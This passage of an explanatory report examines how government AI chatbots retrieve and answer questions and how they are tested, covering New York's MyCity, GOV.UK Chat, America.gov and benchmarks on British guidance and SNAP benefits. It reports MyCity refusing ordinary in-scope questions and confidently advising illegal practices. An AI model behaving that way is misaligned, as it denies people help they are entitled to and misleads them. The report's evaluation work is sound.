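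Filters may then check the draft for forbidden topics, personal information or statements that the retrieved passages do not support. Depending on how strict they are, they can block good answers or let bad ones through. A filter that compares the draft with the retrieved passages also can't detect that a rule is missing if the search never found the page containing it.

Finally, the system attaches links. Some systems have the model cite a passage for each statement, while others add the most relevant pages afterward. In both cases, the linked page can be official and on the right subject but still not support the sentence next to the link. If a chatbot told the woman that an eight-month trip would not affect her plans for citizenship, a link to the USCIS travel page would look convincing. She would have to open the tab about trips longer than a year to see that the page contradicts the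 answer.

### What America.gov has disclosed

The White House and the website have said more about where America.gov gets its information than about how it turns that information into answers. The table combines the site's statements with details from FedScoop and Oberoi. The right-hand column lists what does not appear to be public as of early December 2026.

| Step | Disclosed | Apparently not disclosed |
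|---|---|---|
| Taking and rewriting the question | Accepts follow-up questions, PDFs, and speech in English, Spanish and French; may use approximate location | How it rewrites questions; when it asks the user for missing facts |
| Finding and ranking passages | Uses about 29,000 official websites; updates are supposed to be available immediately | How it ranks pages; whether the responsible agency's page comes first |
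| Writing the answer | Runs on Gemini and Grok | Which model does which job; what instructions they receive |
| Checking the answer | Does not provide campaign or party information | Its other rules; whether it compares answers with their sources |
| Attaching links | Shows sources with its answers | How it chooses them; whether it checks that they support each sentence |

One of the two models might write the answers while the other checks them, or each might answer some of the users. In the second arrangement, two people could get different answers to the same question because different models wrote them. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that some users received answers to political questions and others refusals, but an outsider can't tell whether the models, the filters or small differences in wording were responsible.

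Agencies may have some influence over the search. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is working with America.gov to shape how AI tools interact with its website, according to *VA plans further VA.gov updates as it looks to expand AI integration* (Dille, 2026). If other agencies do the same, they might be able to point the search to their most reliable pages.

Oberoi notes that America.gov advises visitors to double-check important information. This is sensible, but people can only check what they know about. The woman might confirm that her green card is safe but never think to look up the rules on citizenship.

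### How small errors add up

A chatbot must get several steps right to answer correctly, so it can be fairly good at each one and still make many mistakes. The numbers in the following example are assumed, not measured from America.gov or any other chatbot.

Suppose the system finds the right page for 95% of questions, reads it correctly 97% of the time and matches the answer to the person's circumstances 90% of the time. Suppose also that the steps are independent, which means that success at one step does not change the chance of success at another. The share of right answers is then:

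0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90 = 0.829, or about 83%

With one million questions, the results would look like this:

| Result | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Wrong page | 50,000 |
| Right page, but the model misreads it | 28,500 |
| Right page, correctly read, but wrong for this person | 92,150 |
| Right answer | 829,350 |

That makes about 171,000 wrong answers, even though no step fails more than 10% of the time. Under these assumptions, a perfect search would raise the share of right answers only to 87%. If the system matched answers to people's circumstances 98% of the time instead of 90%, the share would rise to 90%. Asking a good follow-up question could therefore raise accuracy more than building a better search engine.

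The steps are unlikely to be fully independent. A question about a rare type of visa, for example, may be hard to search for, hard to answer from the page and hard to apply to one person. With these three rates, 90% of answers would be right if the failures overlapped as much as possible, and 82% if they never overlapped. The estimate of 83% is therefore close to the worst case for these rates, although a real system has steps that the example leaves out, such as rewriting the question.

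The chatbot would usually give people with ordinary circumstances a right answer because the general rule applies to them. More of its errors would affect people with an exception or an unusual history. Some errors are also more serious than others. A wrong opening time might waste an afternoon, but a wrong answer about continuous residence could delay citizenship by years.

### Refusals and coverage

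A chatbot can make fewer mistakes by refusing questions it is likely to get wrong, but this lowers its coverage, the share of people's questions that it answers.

Refusals improve accuracy only if the system can partly predict which of its answers would be wrong. If it refused 200,000 of the million questions at random, 83% of its remaining answers would still be right, and about 166,000 people would get no answer instead of a correct one.

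Suppose instead that the system can partly recognize difficult questions, for example when the search finds no passage that fits well. A moderate rule might then refuse 200,000 questions and prevent 100,000 of the wrong answers, while a strict rule might refuse 400,000 and prevent 140,000.

| Rule | Coverage | Right answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 100% | 829,350 | 170,650 | 83% |
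| Moderate | 80% | 729,350 | 70,650 | 91% |
| Strict | 60% | 569,350 | 30,650 | 95% |

The moderate rule loses one right answer for every wrong answer it prevents. Switching to the strict rule prevents another 40,000 wrong answers but loses another 160,000 right ones, or four for each wrong answer prevented. This pattern is common because a system usually catches the most obvious problems first.

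A single figure can be misleading, because a chatbot can achieve very high accuracy by refusing most questions, or very high coverage by answering almost everything. USCIS's success rate for Emma seems to have had the second problem, since it improved when "I don't know" replies became rarer. A useful report would give both accuracy and coverage. The operator could also vary the rules by subject, so that the chatbot is more cautious about immigration than about national park passes.

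A refusal is less of a problem for the user if a person can take over. Emma can connect some users to staff from Monday to Friday, 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Eastern time, according to Nepyork's *USCIS encourages use of existing live chat feature with virtual assistant Emma* (2024). Ask Jamie could also pass a difficult question to an official, along with the earlier conversation so that the official did not have to start again.

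Newer chatbots don't always let users reach a person. *VA launches AI helpdesk chatbot, with plans for expansion later this year* (Will, 2026) describes an LLM chatbot that VA launched in August 2026 without a way to connect veterans with a person, although the department planned to add live support later in the year. The chatbot was still in testing and carried a warning that its answers might be inaccurate.

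A partial refusal is often better than a complete one. The chatbot could tell the woman that her green card is probably safe but that the trip might affect her citizenship application, and advise her to check with USCIS or a lawyer before she books it.

### Visible and fluent failures

Scripted chatbots tend to fail visibly, by giving no answer or, like Ask Jamie, giving one about the wrong subject. Emma's reply about the eight-month trip is an exception, because it was on the right subject but left out a warning about citizenship. Staff could still find the stored text, add the warning and fix the answer for everyone who asked a matching question.

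An LLM can give a wrong answer in more fluent language. If it receives only the passage on green cards, it might answer that the woman's eight months abroad are well under the one-year limit and that she can care for her mother without worrying about her immigration status. Because the answer uses the details she gave, the chatbot seems to have considered her whole situation. New York's MyCity chatbot gave business owners wrong answers about the law in similarly confident language. Staff can test samples of an LLM's answers and correct the source pages, but later answers may still be wrong.

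An LLM can handle questions that a scripted chatbot can't, and staff don't have to write 15 versions of each question. It can also work in many languages without a separate set of stored answers for each, whereas USCIS opened its Spanish version of Emma six months after the English one. A person can also ask about several things at once, which GovTech told users of Ask Jamie not to do.

The woman could therefore write one message in Spanish about her mother, her green card and her plans for citizenship. If the search finds the passage on continuous residence, an LLM chatbot can warn her about the six-month rule before she leaves.

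## New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City ran an LLM chatbot for business owners from the fall of 2023 until early 2026. Reporters, a housing lawyer and city auditors tested it and recorded its mistakes, so it is probably the best-documented failure of a government chatbot.

### The launch in 2023

Mayor Eric Adams introduced the chatbot on October 16, 2023, although city auditors later dated its launch to September. It was part of MyCity Business, a website for people opening or running a business. A restaurant owner in New York may need to deal with separate agencies for health, buildings, fire safety and consumer rules, each with its own permits and web pages.

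The NYC Mayor's Office promised in a 2023 press release, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, that the chatbot would provide “actionable and trusted information” from more than 2,000 web pages. The topics included how to comply with regulations and “avoid violations and fines”.

According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023), Adams warned at the launch that an AI system with access to the whole internet would pick up misinformation. He said New York had limited its chatbot to sources it knew to be accurate, so people would get “the accurate and correct information”. Kevin Kim, the commissioner of small business services, called the chatbot “your new executive assistant” and told owners they would never again have to go from page to page.

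The chatbot's own page was more cautious, warning of occasional “incorrect, harmful or biased content”, and the city told users to verify the answers, as Government Technology's *NYC Releases AI Action Plan, Business-Focused AI Chatbot* (2023) reported. At launch, the chatbot used only pages from Kim's department as sources.

The city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) led the work with outside partners. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud service and used a model from OpenAI. *New York City's AI Chatbot Keeps Getting Facts Wrong* (Shibu, 2024) cites an ABC report that the city spent $600,000 to build the chatbot's foundation. By October 2025, the city had spent more than $100 million on the whole MyCity portal.

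### The Markup's investigation

The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that covers technology, published its investigation on March 29, 2024, with two local newsrooms, THE CITY and Documented. Its reporters asked the chatbot questions that a landlord, shopkeeper or employer might ask and compared the answers with the law. Rosalind Black, the citywide housing director at Legal Services NYC, then tested it herself and found more mistakes.

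The table compares the chatbot's answers with the law. The answers come from a reprint of The Markup's article *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026).

| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law in New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants with Section 8 vouchers or other rental assistance? | No | Yes, with a minor exception for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
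| Can a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | No, once the tenant has lived there for 30 days; the landlord must go to court to evict |
| Is there a limit on the rent? | No | Yes, for the many rent-stabilized apartments |
| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No; a 2020 law requires businesses to accept it |
| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though some employers can count tips toward the minimum wage |
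| Are there rules on telling staff about schedule changes? | No | Yes, for employers such as fast food chains |
| Can a funeral home conceal its prices? | Yes | No; a federal rule forbids it |

Section 8 is a federal program that pays part of a low-income tenant's rent. When ten Markup staff members separately asked whether buildings had to accept its vouchers, the chatbot incorrectly told all ten no, though it had once given a reporter the correct answer. If both answers had been equally likely, it would have been wrong all ten times only about once in 1,000 tries, so the wrong answer was clearly its usual one.

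The Markup did not measure how often the chatbot was wrong overall. It is hard to know whether anyone acted on the answers, but the head of a restaurant trade group told The Markup that a business owner had already alerted him to inaccuracies.

### Likely causes

The city has not published the passages that the chatbot retrieved or the instructions it received, so most explanations of its errors are inferences.

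One likely cause of the chatbot's errors is missing source pages. In a reply published by the New York City Comptroller (2025), OTI described the original sources as guidance on opening and operating small businesses, covering taxes, registration, licensing and training programs. That description doesn't mention housing law. Quartz found a city web page explaining that discrimination based on lawful source of income had been illegal since 2008, and the city's consumer and worker protection agency had posted guidance on the cash rule. The chatbot's search may never have reached either page.

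The chatbot's answers would have been right in many other places, since landlords in much of the country can legally refuse housing vouchers and shops can refuse cash. This suggests that the model relied on its general training instead of local law. A model can do this when its search finds nothing useful, and most American text about renting or running a shop is not about New York City.

This doesn't explain the answer about tips, because federal law also bars employers from keeping them. According to Wilkins, a correspondent at Futurism, the chatbot cited relevant information but wrongly concluded that “you are allowed to take a portion of your worker's tips”, so the model seems to have misread its source.

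The chatbot's original model was weak even for its time. Fraser told the City Council in September 2024 that the city had upgraded from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, according to citymeetings.nyc (2024), which transcribes public meetings. OpenAI had released GPT-4 seven months before the chatbot launched. Today's models would rarely make the mistake about tips, but a better model can't retrieve a page missing from its sources.

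The city did some testing before the launch. Fraser said at the time that business owners had helped make sure the site was right. OTI later gave auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test it described as red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad answers. The auditors could not tell from the summary whether anyone had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

The city could have run a more useful test by asking the chatbot perhaps 200 common questions, including obvious topics such as housing vouchers and cash payments, and comparing its replies with answers approved by lawyers at the responsible agencies. The city has not shown that it ran such a test, and it probably didn't, because even a short list of questions would have exposed several of these errors.

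The chatbot also had no effective rule against answering legal questions its sources did not cover. Refusing all legal questions would have been difficult because the city had advertised the chatbot as a guide to compliance.

At a panel in March 2024, before the investigation came out, Kim said the chatbot had “garnered trust”. A partner at Nuvalence, a company that worked on it, recalled that Kim's team always asked, “How do we get to yes?” Both remarks come from a recording described in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

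### Disclaimers and the pilot defense

The city kept the chatbot online. Within days it changed the page to describe the chatbot more prominently as “a beta product” and to tell users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. Despite the new warning, the chatbot answered yes when The Markup asked whether it could use the chatbot for professional business advice.

Adams admitted that the chatbot was wrong in some areas but argued that a new technology has to go into real use before its makers can fix it. He said "only those who are fearful" would abandon it (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*). His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the chatbot to MapQuest, an early online map service that started badly and improved.

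This defense is partly right. People ask questions that no test team would think of, and the city corrected some answers within about a week of the investigation. But the worst errors concerned well-known laws, which staff could have checked before the launch. A café owner who stops taking cash may also not learn of the mistake until an inspector visits, whereas a driver soon notices when a map is wrong.

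The city could also have gathered real questions from a small group of business owners who knew they were testing the chatbot, much as Britain tested its government chatbot in stages. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called Adams's approach "reckless and irresponsible". Los Angeles had been more cautious, using chatbots that relied on carefully chosen content and no LLM.

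### Later retests

The early retests had mixed results. Quartz got a correct answer about housing vouchers. But on April 3, 2024, the chatbot suggested to Offenhartz that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. It also said a restaurant could serve cheese with rat bites if it informed customers.

Shibu found that the city had corrected some of the wrong answers reported in The Markup's article, but the chatbot still answered that stores could refuse cash. It gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour, the rate until the end of 2023, instead of $16. It also misstated a new rule on credit card surcharges. These mistakes could have come from outdated pages or old training data.

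The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that officials then improved some of the chatbot's answers but also appeared to limit the kinds of questions it would answer. In March 2025 OTI widened the chatbot's range of subjects again by adding articles from 311, the city's general information service.

The most detailed review is the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report* (2025) on MyCity, published on December 30. The comptroller is an elected official who audits city agencies. By then, many of the recorded problems were refusals of reasonable questions. The chatbot turned away questions about trash collection, business licenses and cash assistance, replying that it only covered New York City government topics, even though all three are city government topics. OTI's own staff had examined 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, and it had failed to answer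 23.

Small changes in wording also affected the chatbot's answers. It gave no useful answer when asked about summer camps for a “kid 5 year old” but a detailed answer when asked about camps for a “5 year old kid”. The auditors worried that this would particularly affect people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language. When they asked the same question about restaurant trash twice, the chatbot refused to answer the first time but answered the second time.

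OTI disputed the findings, reporting that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate each week and accusing the auditors of relying on isolated examples. The auditors replied that OTI had calculated its rate from the wrong count of prompts. Using the number of questions asked, they put accuracy for August 2025 at between 84.8% and 92.7%, or roughly one failure in every seven to fourteen questions. OTI was right that a few examples can't establish an error rate, and the auditors did not claim that their tests represented all answers. But OTI's staff had graded the chatbot themselves, and they recorded no inconsistent responses in their August report, although the auditors found some easily.

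The auditors and OTI also disagreed about user feedback. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions. Seventy people rated an answer, and 50 of them gave a thumbs down. The auditors reported this as 71% dissatisfaction, while OTI put negative feedback at around 2.25% of all responses. Since 50 is about 2.3% of 2,200, both figures probably describe much the same complaints. The auditors' figure could be too high because people with a complaint may be more likely to leave a rating, but OTI in effect counted everyone who left no rating as satisfied.

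The MyCity chatbot received only about 35 questions a day. A scripted chatbot at the city's youth department, which covers after-school and family programs, averages 2,100 requests a day, according to City & State (2026). The gap is large, though the two counts may not be strictly comparable.

### The decision to close it

More than two years after the launch, OTI told the auditors that it had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing. Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026. At a press conference late that month, he named the chatbot as a possible saving while discussing a $12 billion budget gap. He called it “functionally unusable” and said it cost around half a million dollars. His spokesperson said a member of his transition team had seen the reporting by The Markup and THE CITY and suggested the cut.

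The case for closing the chatbot rested more on its poor quality than on the money. The half a million dollars Mamdani cited is about 1/24,000 of the budget gap, and he acknowledged that it would not close the gap. His figure is close to the reported cost of building the chatbot, which the city could not recover. The Markup could not establish how much the chatbot cost to run.

By February 4, 2026, the city had taken the chatbot down. A notice on its page said that the “beta test has ended” and directed visitors to NYC.gov. As of early December, the city does not appear to have announced a replacement. In July, Mamdani introduced teams of technologists whose work includes making city platforms easier to use, according to the NYC Mayor's Office (2026).

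### Conditions behind the failure

The table lists the conditions that seem to have produced the failure and a way to check for each one in another chatbot.

| Condition in New York | Evidence | Check for another system |
|---|---|---|
| The sources did not cover subjects that users asked about | Inferred from OTI's description of the sources | Pick 50 likely questions and see whether the indexed pages answer each one |
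| The model filled gaps from general knowledge | Inferred from answers that would be right elsewhere | Ask about rules that differ from those in most of the country |
| The chatbot answered legal questions wrongly instead of refusing | Documented | Ask a legal question that the sources do not cover |
| The city opened it to everyone without showing that it had tested answers against the law | Documented, though an unpublished test is possible | Ask for the test questions, approved answers, score and date |
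| The city promised accurate answers about compliance but told users not to rely on them | Documented | Compare the advertising with the disclaimer |
| Identical or similar questions got different answers | Documented | Ask each question ten times, then reword it |
| The operator graded its own chatbot and disputed outside results | Documented | Find out who grades the answers, and whether refusals count |
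| Outsiders found serious errors before the city corrected them | Documented | Ask how many errors staff found before the public did, and how quickly they fixed them |

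## What tests show about the accuracy of government chatbots

Since New York opened its MyCity chatbot, governments and outside researchers have tested LLMs on many thousands of questions about public services. The British government has published results from its trials of a GOV.UK chatbot, and other groups have measured how well commercial models explain British guidance and American food benefits. America.gov has no published accuracy figure.

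### Five measures of answer quality

In *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions*, Propel, a company with an app for people who receive SNAP, asked AI models, "I have $10,000 in the bank, can I be eligible for SNAP?" SNAP, formerly called food stamps, helps people with low incomes buy groceries. The right answer depends on the state. According to Willison's *Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino's SNAP evals* (2025), Texas limits the savings of every applicant, while California has no limit for the vast majority.

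A tester can check at least five things about a chatbot's answer. The examples below imagine that a woman in California asked the question.

| Measure | What a tester checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the statements are true for this person | It tells her that her savings disqualify her |
| Completeness | Whether the answer includes everything she needs | It tells her that her savings don't matter, but not that her income does |
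| Support | Whether the linked page backs up the answer | It links to a page about Texas |
| Consistency | Whether she gets the same answer if she asks again or rewords the question | It answers yes in the morning and no in the afternoon |
| Proper refusal | Whether it declines when it should, and only then | It guesses without knowing her state, or refuses after she has named it |

A chatbot can do well on one measure and badly on another. An official page may fully support an answer that is wrong because the page is out of date. MyCity's answers about housing vouchers were fairly consistent but wrong.

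The Government Digital Service (GDS) uses all five measures for GOV.UK Chat, along with a sixth criterion, the risk that an inappropriate answer damages the government's reputation (*Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026).

User satisfaction doesn't measure any of these things. People usually ask because they don't know the answer, so they can't easily judge whether the reply is right. The woman in California might rate a clear, polite but wrong "no" as useful, and then never apply.

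Figures for completed conversations also do not show whether the answers were correct. In February 2019, USA.gov put a scripted chatbot called Sam on three of its pages. According to *Breaking into Artificial Intelligence* (2019), 78% of the more than 4,000 people who used Sam in just over a month had “successfully asked their question and gotten an answer”.

### The GOV.UK Chat trials

GDS built the first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023. It retrieved GOV.UK pages and passed them to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the model MyCity also started with. Unlike New York, GDS expanded access gradually. Government staff tried to break the chatbot, then about a dozen users tested it, before GDS invited 1,000 people to a private pilot.

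Experts who checked a sample of answers from the Government Digital Service (GDS) chatbot found that they fell short of the accuracy GOV.UK requires, according to *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). GDS did not give a percentage for accuracy. It also saw a few hallucinations, mostly when a question was ambiguous or inappropriate. Of the 157 people who answered a survey, nearly 70% found the responses useful and just under 65% were satisfied.

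Some users played down the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. This is a particular problem for a government chatbot because people extend the trust that staff earned by checking every page to answers that nobody has checked. GDS delayed the chatbot's general release and continued testing.

These results are now history. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and GDS has since rebuilt most of the system.

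| Stage | People | Questions | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private pilot, 2023 | 1,000 invited | Not given | Nearly 70% of those surveyed found it useful; accuracy too low |
| Web pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 | Some users got no answer because of how they phrased the question |
| App pilot, 2025 | 641 | 2,670 | 73% of those surveyed found it useful |
| Quiet release in the app, from March 26, 2026 | More than 7,800 by mid-May | More than 15,000 | Same level of performance as the app pilot |

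The web pilot recruited people through links on selected business pages, as a product manager at the Government Digital Service (GDS) explained under its *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). In GDS's study of the pilot, staff and experts scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs, 99 people each attempted five timed tasks, and 15 kept a week-long diary of their chatbot use.

GDS changed the system to deal with the problems it found. The prototype handled whole pages, some of which were too long for the model. GDS now divides pages into sections and keeps the headings with each one, so a passage about students still carries the heading that limits it to students. It also worked out which types of GOV.UK document should get more weight, and the search ranks current guidance higher.

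The chatbot can now ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question, and it can give a partial answer when GOV.UK covers only part of a question. One set of filters now screens questions before the model writes anything, and another checks the answer afterward. GDS also moved from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's Claude models.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) report *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) says the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% on the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. GDS credits both its data scientists and better models, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. The chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope.

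The two rates need to be read together. If the 90% applies to the answers the chatbot gives, then 1,000 questions within its scope would produce:

- 120 questions with no answer
- 792 accurate answers
- 88 answers with something wrong or missing

About 79% of people with a suitable question would therefore get a fully accurate answer. GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published GOV.UK content, and many of the answers that failed addressed only part of the question. New York's auditors put MyCity's accuracy at between about 85% and 93%, but the figures can't be compared because the two governments graded such different things.

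The survey results are much weaker evidence than the accuracy scores. Only 45 people answered the app survey, and 33 of them (73%) found the chatbot useful. With so few responses, the true share among all the pilot's users could easily be from 59% to 84%. GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions in the same pilot. If the 90% accuracy score comes from that review, chance would shift it by less than two percentage points.

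GDS graded its own chatbot, as New York did. It used both outside subject experts and automated tools. It has published its methods in some detail, but not the full set of questions and grades that others would need to check the 90% figure. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, helped test the chatbot's safety. During the two public pilots, people made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful response, and GDS reports that all failed. This is reassuring about abuse, but it is little evidence that ordinary answers on benefits are right.

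GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer. GDS found that people were happier with faster replies, but it chose accuracy over speed. GDS could show the start of an answer while the model writes the rest, but it would first have to redesign some safety filters.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) officially launched the chatbot in the GOV.UK app on May 14, 2026, nearly three years after the first prototype. Most questions since its quiet release had been about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The chatbot is available only in the app. GDS planned to begin testing ways to bring it to the GOV.UK website later in 2026, but as of early December it does not appear to have announced a launch there.

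### CitizenQuery-UK

The Open Data Institute, a London nonprofit, led the largest independent test of models on British government questions. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,781 GOV.UK pages and used an LLM to write questions and expected answers from them. The resulting set, CitizenQuery-UK, has 22,066 pairs. The questions imitate how people write on forums such as Reddit, and each is attributed to an imagined person with a given age group, education, income and region.

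The researchers put the questions to 11 models without web search. The test therefore measures what the models learned in training and does not show how well a chatbot uses pages retrieved from GOV.UK.

Another model broke each answer into separate claims and checked them against the facts in the expected answer. The score combines precision, the share of the model's claims that have support, with recall, the number of supported claims divided by the number of expected facts, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the expected answer has 10 facts and the model makes 12 claims, 9 of which have support. Precision is 9/12, or 0.75, and recall is 9/10, or 0.90. The final score is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either number is low:

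2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) = 0.82

The table gives the results for four of the models when they saw no sample answers first.

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Questions not answered | Extra claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

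GPT-5.2 had a higher median score than Claude 4.5 Haiku but a lower mean. Its typical answer was nearly perfect, but enough answers scored close to zero to pull the average down. A government that tests such a chatbot with only a few questions will usually miss the bad answers.

The models also declined to answer at most about once in 70 questions, even though a model that can't look anything up should sometimes decline for lack of information.

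When the researchers showed the models three sample answers, most wrote shorter replies, and five of the six that did so scored lower. Shorter answers are therefore not necessarily more accurate. Governments have good reasons to want short replies, but they should test what is lost by shortening them.

The scores may be too low, because a model loses points for a true and useful statement that the expected answer leaves out. They may also be too high, because the checking may have been too generous. Expected answers average about 500 characters, or roughly 80 words, which might hold ten facts. If so, Claude 4.5 Haiku made about 27 claims in a typical answer, and its score implies that those ten facts supported about 21 of them. The researchers found few repeated claims, so the small model that did the checking, Llama 3.1 8B, probably accepted some that the expected answer did not contain.

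Human reviewers examined only 100 of the question pairs. Several of the models were small and cheap, and AI companies have since released much stronger ones. The test is most useful as a warning about asking a commercial chatbot with web search turned off.

### Tests on food benefits

SNAP is a harder subject because federal law sets the framework, the states run the program and choose among options, and county offices in some states do much of the work.

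Propel first tested models on plain facts about SNAP and then on more nuanced skills, according to its *Building a SNAP LLM eval*. It also asked about 45 models from the main AI companies a question about $10,000 in savings. Guarino, who ran that test, reports in *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions* that the newer models did much better. Because the test used a single question, it can show progress over time but not how often a model is right about SNAP in general.

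*Public Benefits Bench* (2026) is a much broader test, with 459 SNAP questions covering every state, Guam and the Virgin Islands. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, wrote the questions with its partners. For each question, policy experts approved a list of about seven things that a good answer should include. The published scores come from 230 of the questions.

One AI model played the person seeking help and answered the tested model's follow-up questions. A second model graded the conversation against the experts' list. The tested model could search the web, so the setup resembled a person's conversation with a commercial chatbot.

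America.gov runs on Gemini and Grok, though the government has not disclosed which versions. As of October 12, 2026, these models had the following scores:

| Model | Share of criteria met | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (highest score) | 76.9% | 30 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.8% | 26 minutes |
| Grok 4.6 | 66.9% | 26 minutes |
| Grok 4.7 | 65.6% | 17 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.3% | 3 minutes |
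| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 53.8% | 3 minutes |
| Grok 4.3 | 51.7% | 3 minutes |

Both families have improved quickly. The best Gemini model in October met 16 percentage points more of the criteria than the version from February. But it took 26 minutes to reply, more than eight times as long as the earlier version, and few people would wait that long for a website. If America.gov uses a version that answers within seconds, it might do considerably worse. But America.gov might also do better than these scores suggest, because it searches official sites instead of the whole web.

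The score is the average share of criteria that the answers met. In June, when the top score was 71.7%, Vals AI wrote that people were still getting incorrect answers nearly 30% of the time, but the score doesn't measure how often answers are incorrect. An average of 70% could mean that every answer was missing something, or that 70% of the answers met all the criteria and the rest met none. A missing item could be as important as the income limit or as minor as a tip about keeping the card safe.

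The automated grader was also somewhat stricter than experts. Of 124 criteria that both graded, it failed 15 that the experts passed and passed 7 that they failed, so the true scores may be several points higher.

Follow-up questions seem to help a lot. On average, models met 28% of the criteria with a single reply and no web search. Web search alone raised this to 33%, conversation alone to 53%, and both together to 58%. This fits the earlier calculation, in which matching an answer to a person's circumstances mattered more than a perfect search.

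The size of the benefit is uncertain, though. In the June version of the test, now archived as Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), conversation added only about 7 percentage points, roughly the same as web search. The AI model that played the applicant may also have helped too much. In one published example, it had notes on what a good answer should contain and asked follow-up questions about some of those points, which a real applicant would not know to do.

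That example concerned a person in Missouri who was no longer eligible for benefits and wanted to know how long they could use the money left on their card. States can remove unused benefits nine months after the last account activity or nine months after each deposit. The model couldn't find out which rule Missouri used, because the state's website did not explain it and its policy memos were password-protected. The model said so and advised the person to spend each deposit within nine months, which is safe under both rules. According to the notes, Missouri counts the nine months from each deposit.

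The model handled the missing rule well, but even a better model could not have found it, because the state hadn't published it. The experts found that models did worst when the answer depended on local office procedures, recent changes in the law or several rules at once. Models also did badly on questions about denied applications and fraud, though the test has only nine questions on those two topics.

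### What is known about America.gov

When the White House launched America.gov, it promised current answers to whatever people asked, Scribner reported. The site also includes a promise that third parties never influence the accuracy of its answers. As of early December 2026, neither the White House nor GSA appears to have published an accuracy rate, test questions or the results of any pre-launch trial. No independent group appears to have published a systematic evaluation.

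The most substantial hands-on test seems to be *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026). Gounder, a doctor who reports for CBS News, asked the chatbot 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other health topics, and got both right and wrong answers. These questions don't measure how well the chatbot explains passports or Social Security, so a test of its practical advice would need to include questions about those services.

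In the TechRadar review *I tried America.gov, the new AI-powered front door to the US government*, Eric Hal Schwartz called the site useful but was less sure about the plan to have it handle matters such as passports and Medicare, which would require much more trust.

Lotz reported that the site gave mixed responses to political questions, which puts its consistency in some doubt. Those questions are unusually sensitive, though, so the finding may not apply to questions about replacing a Social Security card.

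These early tests show that America.gov can give useful answers and that it makes mistakes, but they can't show how often it does either. Journalists tend to choose difficult or newsworthy questions, which would make the error rate look too high. Testing with the site's own suggested questions would probably make it look too low.

### How many questions a test needs

Even a perfect result can hide many errors if the test is small. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong answers to 3% of all the questions people ask. The chance that it gets one randomly chosen question right is 97%, and the chance that it gets 100 of them right in a row is:

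0.97^100 = 0.048, or about 5%

A chatbot that sometimes makes mistakes could, with some luck, answer 100 test questions without an error. When a test finds no errors, statisticians usually take the highest error rate compatible with it to be the one that would produce such a result 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives a quick estimate of that rate.

| Questions tested with no errors | Highest compatible error rate |
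|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 37 | 8% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If Gounder had found no errors in her 37 questions, the true error rate for similar questions could still have been 8%. A service with a 3% error rate would give 30,000 wrong answers to a million questions.

If a chatbot gets 5 out of 100 test answers wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. If the operator then fixed the problem and found two errors in the next 100 answers, they could not be confident that the chatbot had improved.

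An overall figure can also hide a problem in one state. A test of 1,000 questions spread evenly over 50 states has only 20 for each state. Even if a chatbot answered all 20 Missouri questions correctly, its error rate there could still be 14%.

This arithmetic works only if the questions are a random sample of what people ask. A thousand questions that staff made up could miss a common problem, and asking one question a hundred times tests consistency but not general accuracy. GDS could review real conversations from its pilots. This may be harder for America.gov if it keeps only hashes of people's questions. GSA could then ask some users for permission to save the text for testing.

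### Comparison with other sources of advice

Supporters of government chatbots can reasonably ask whether people would do better elsewhere, since other sources also make mistakes. Someone with a question about SNAP might instead call the state office, search the web, ask a commercial chatbot or give up. Phone waits at state SNAP offices routinely exceed an hour, according to Vals AI.

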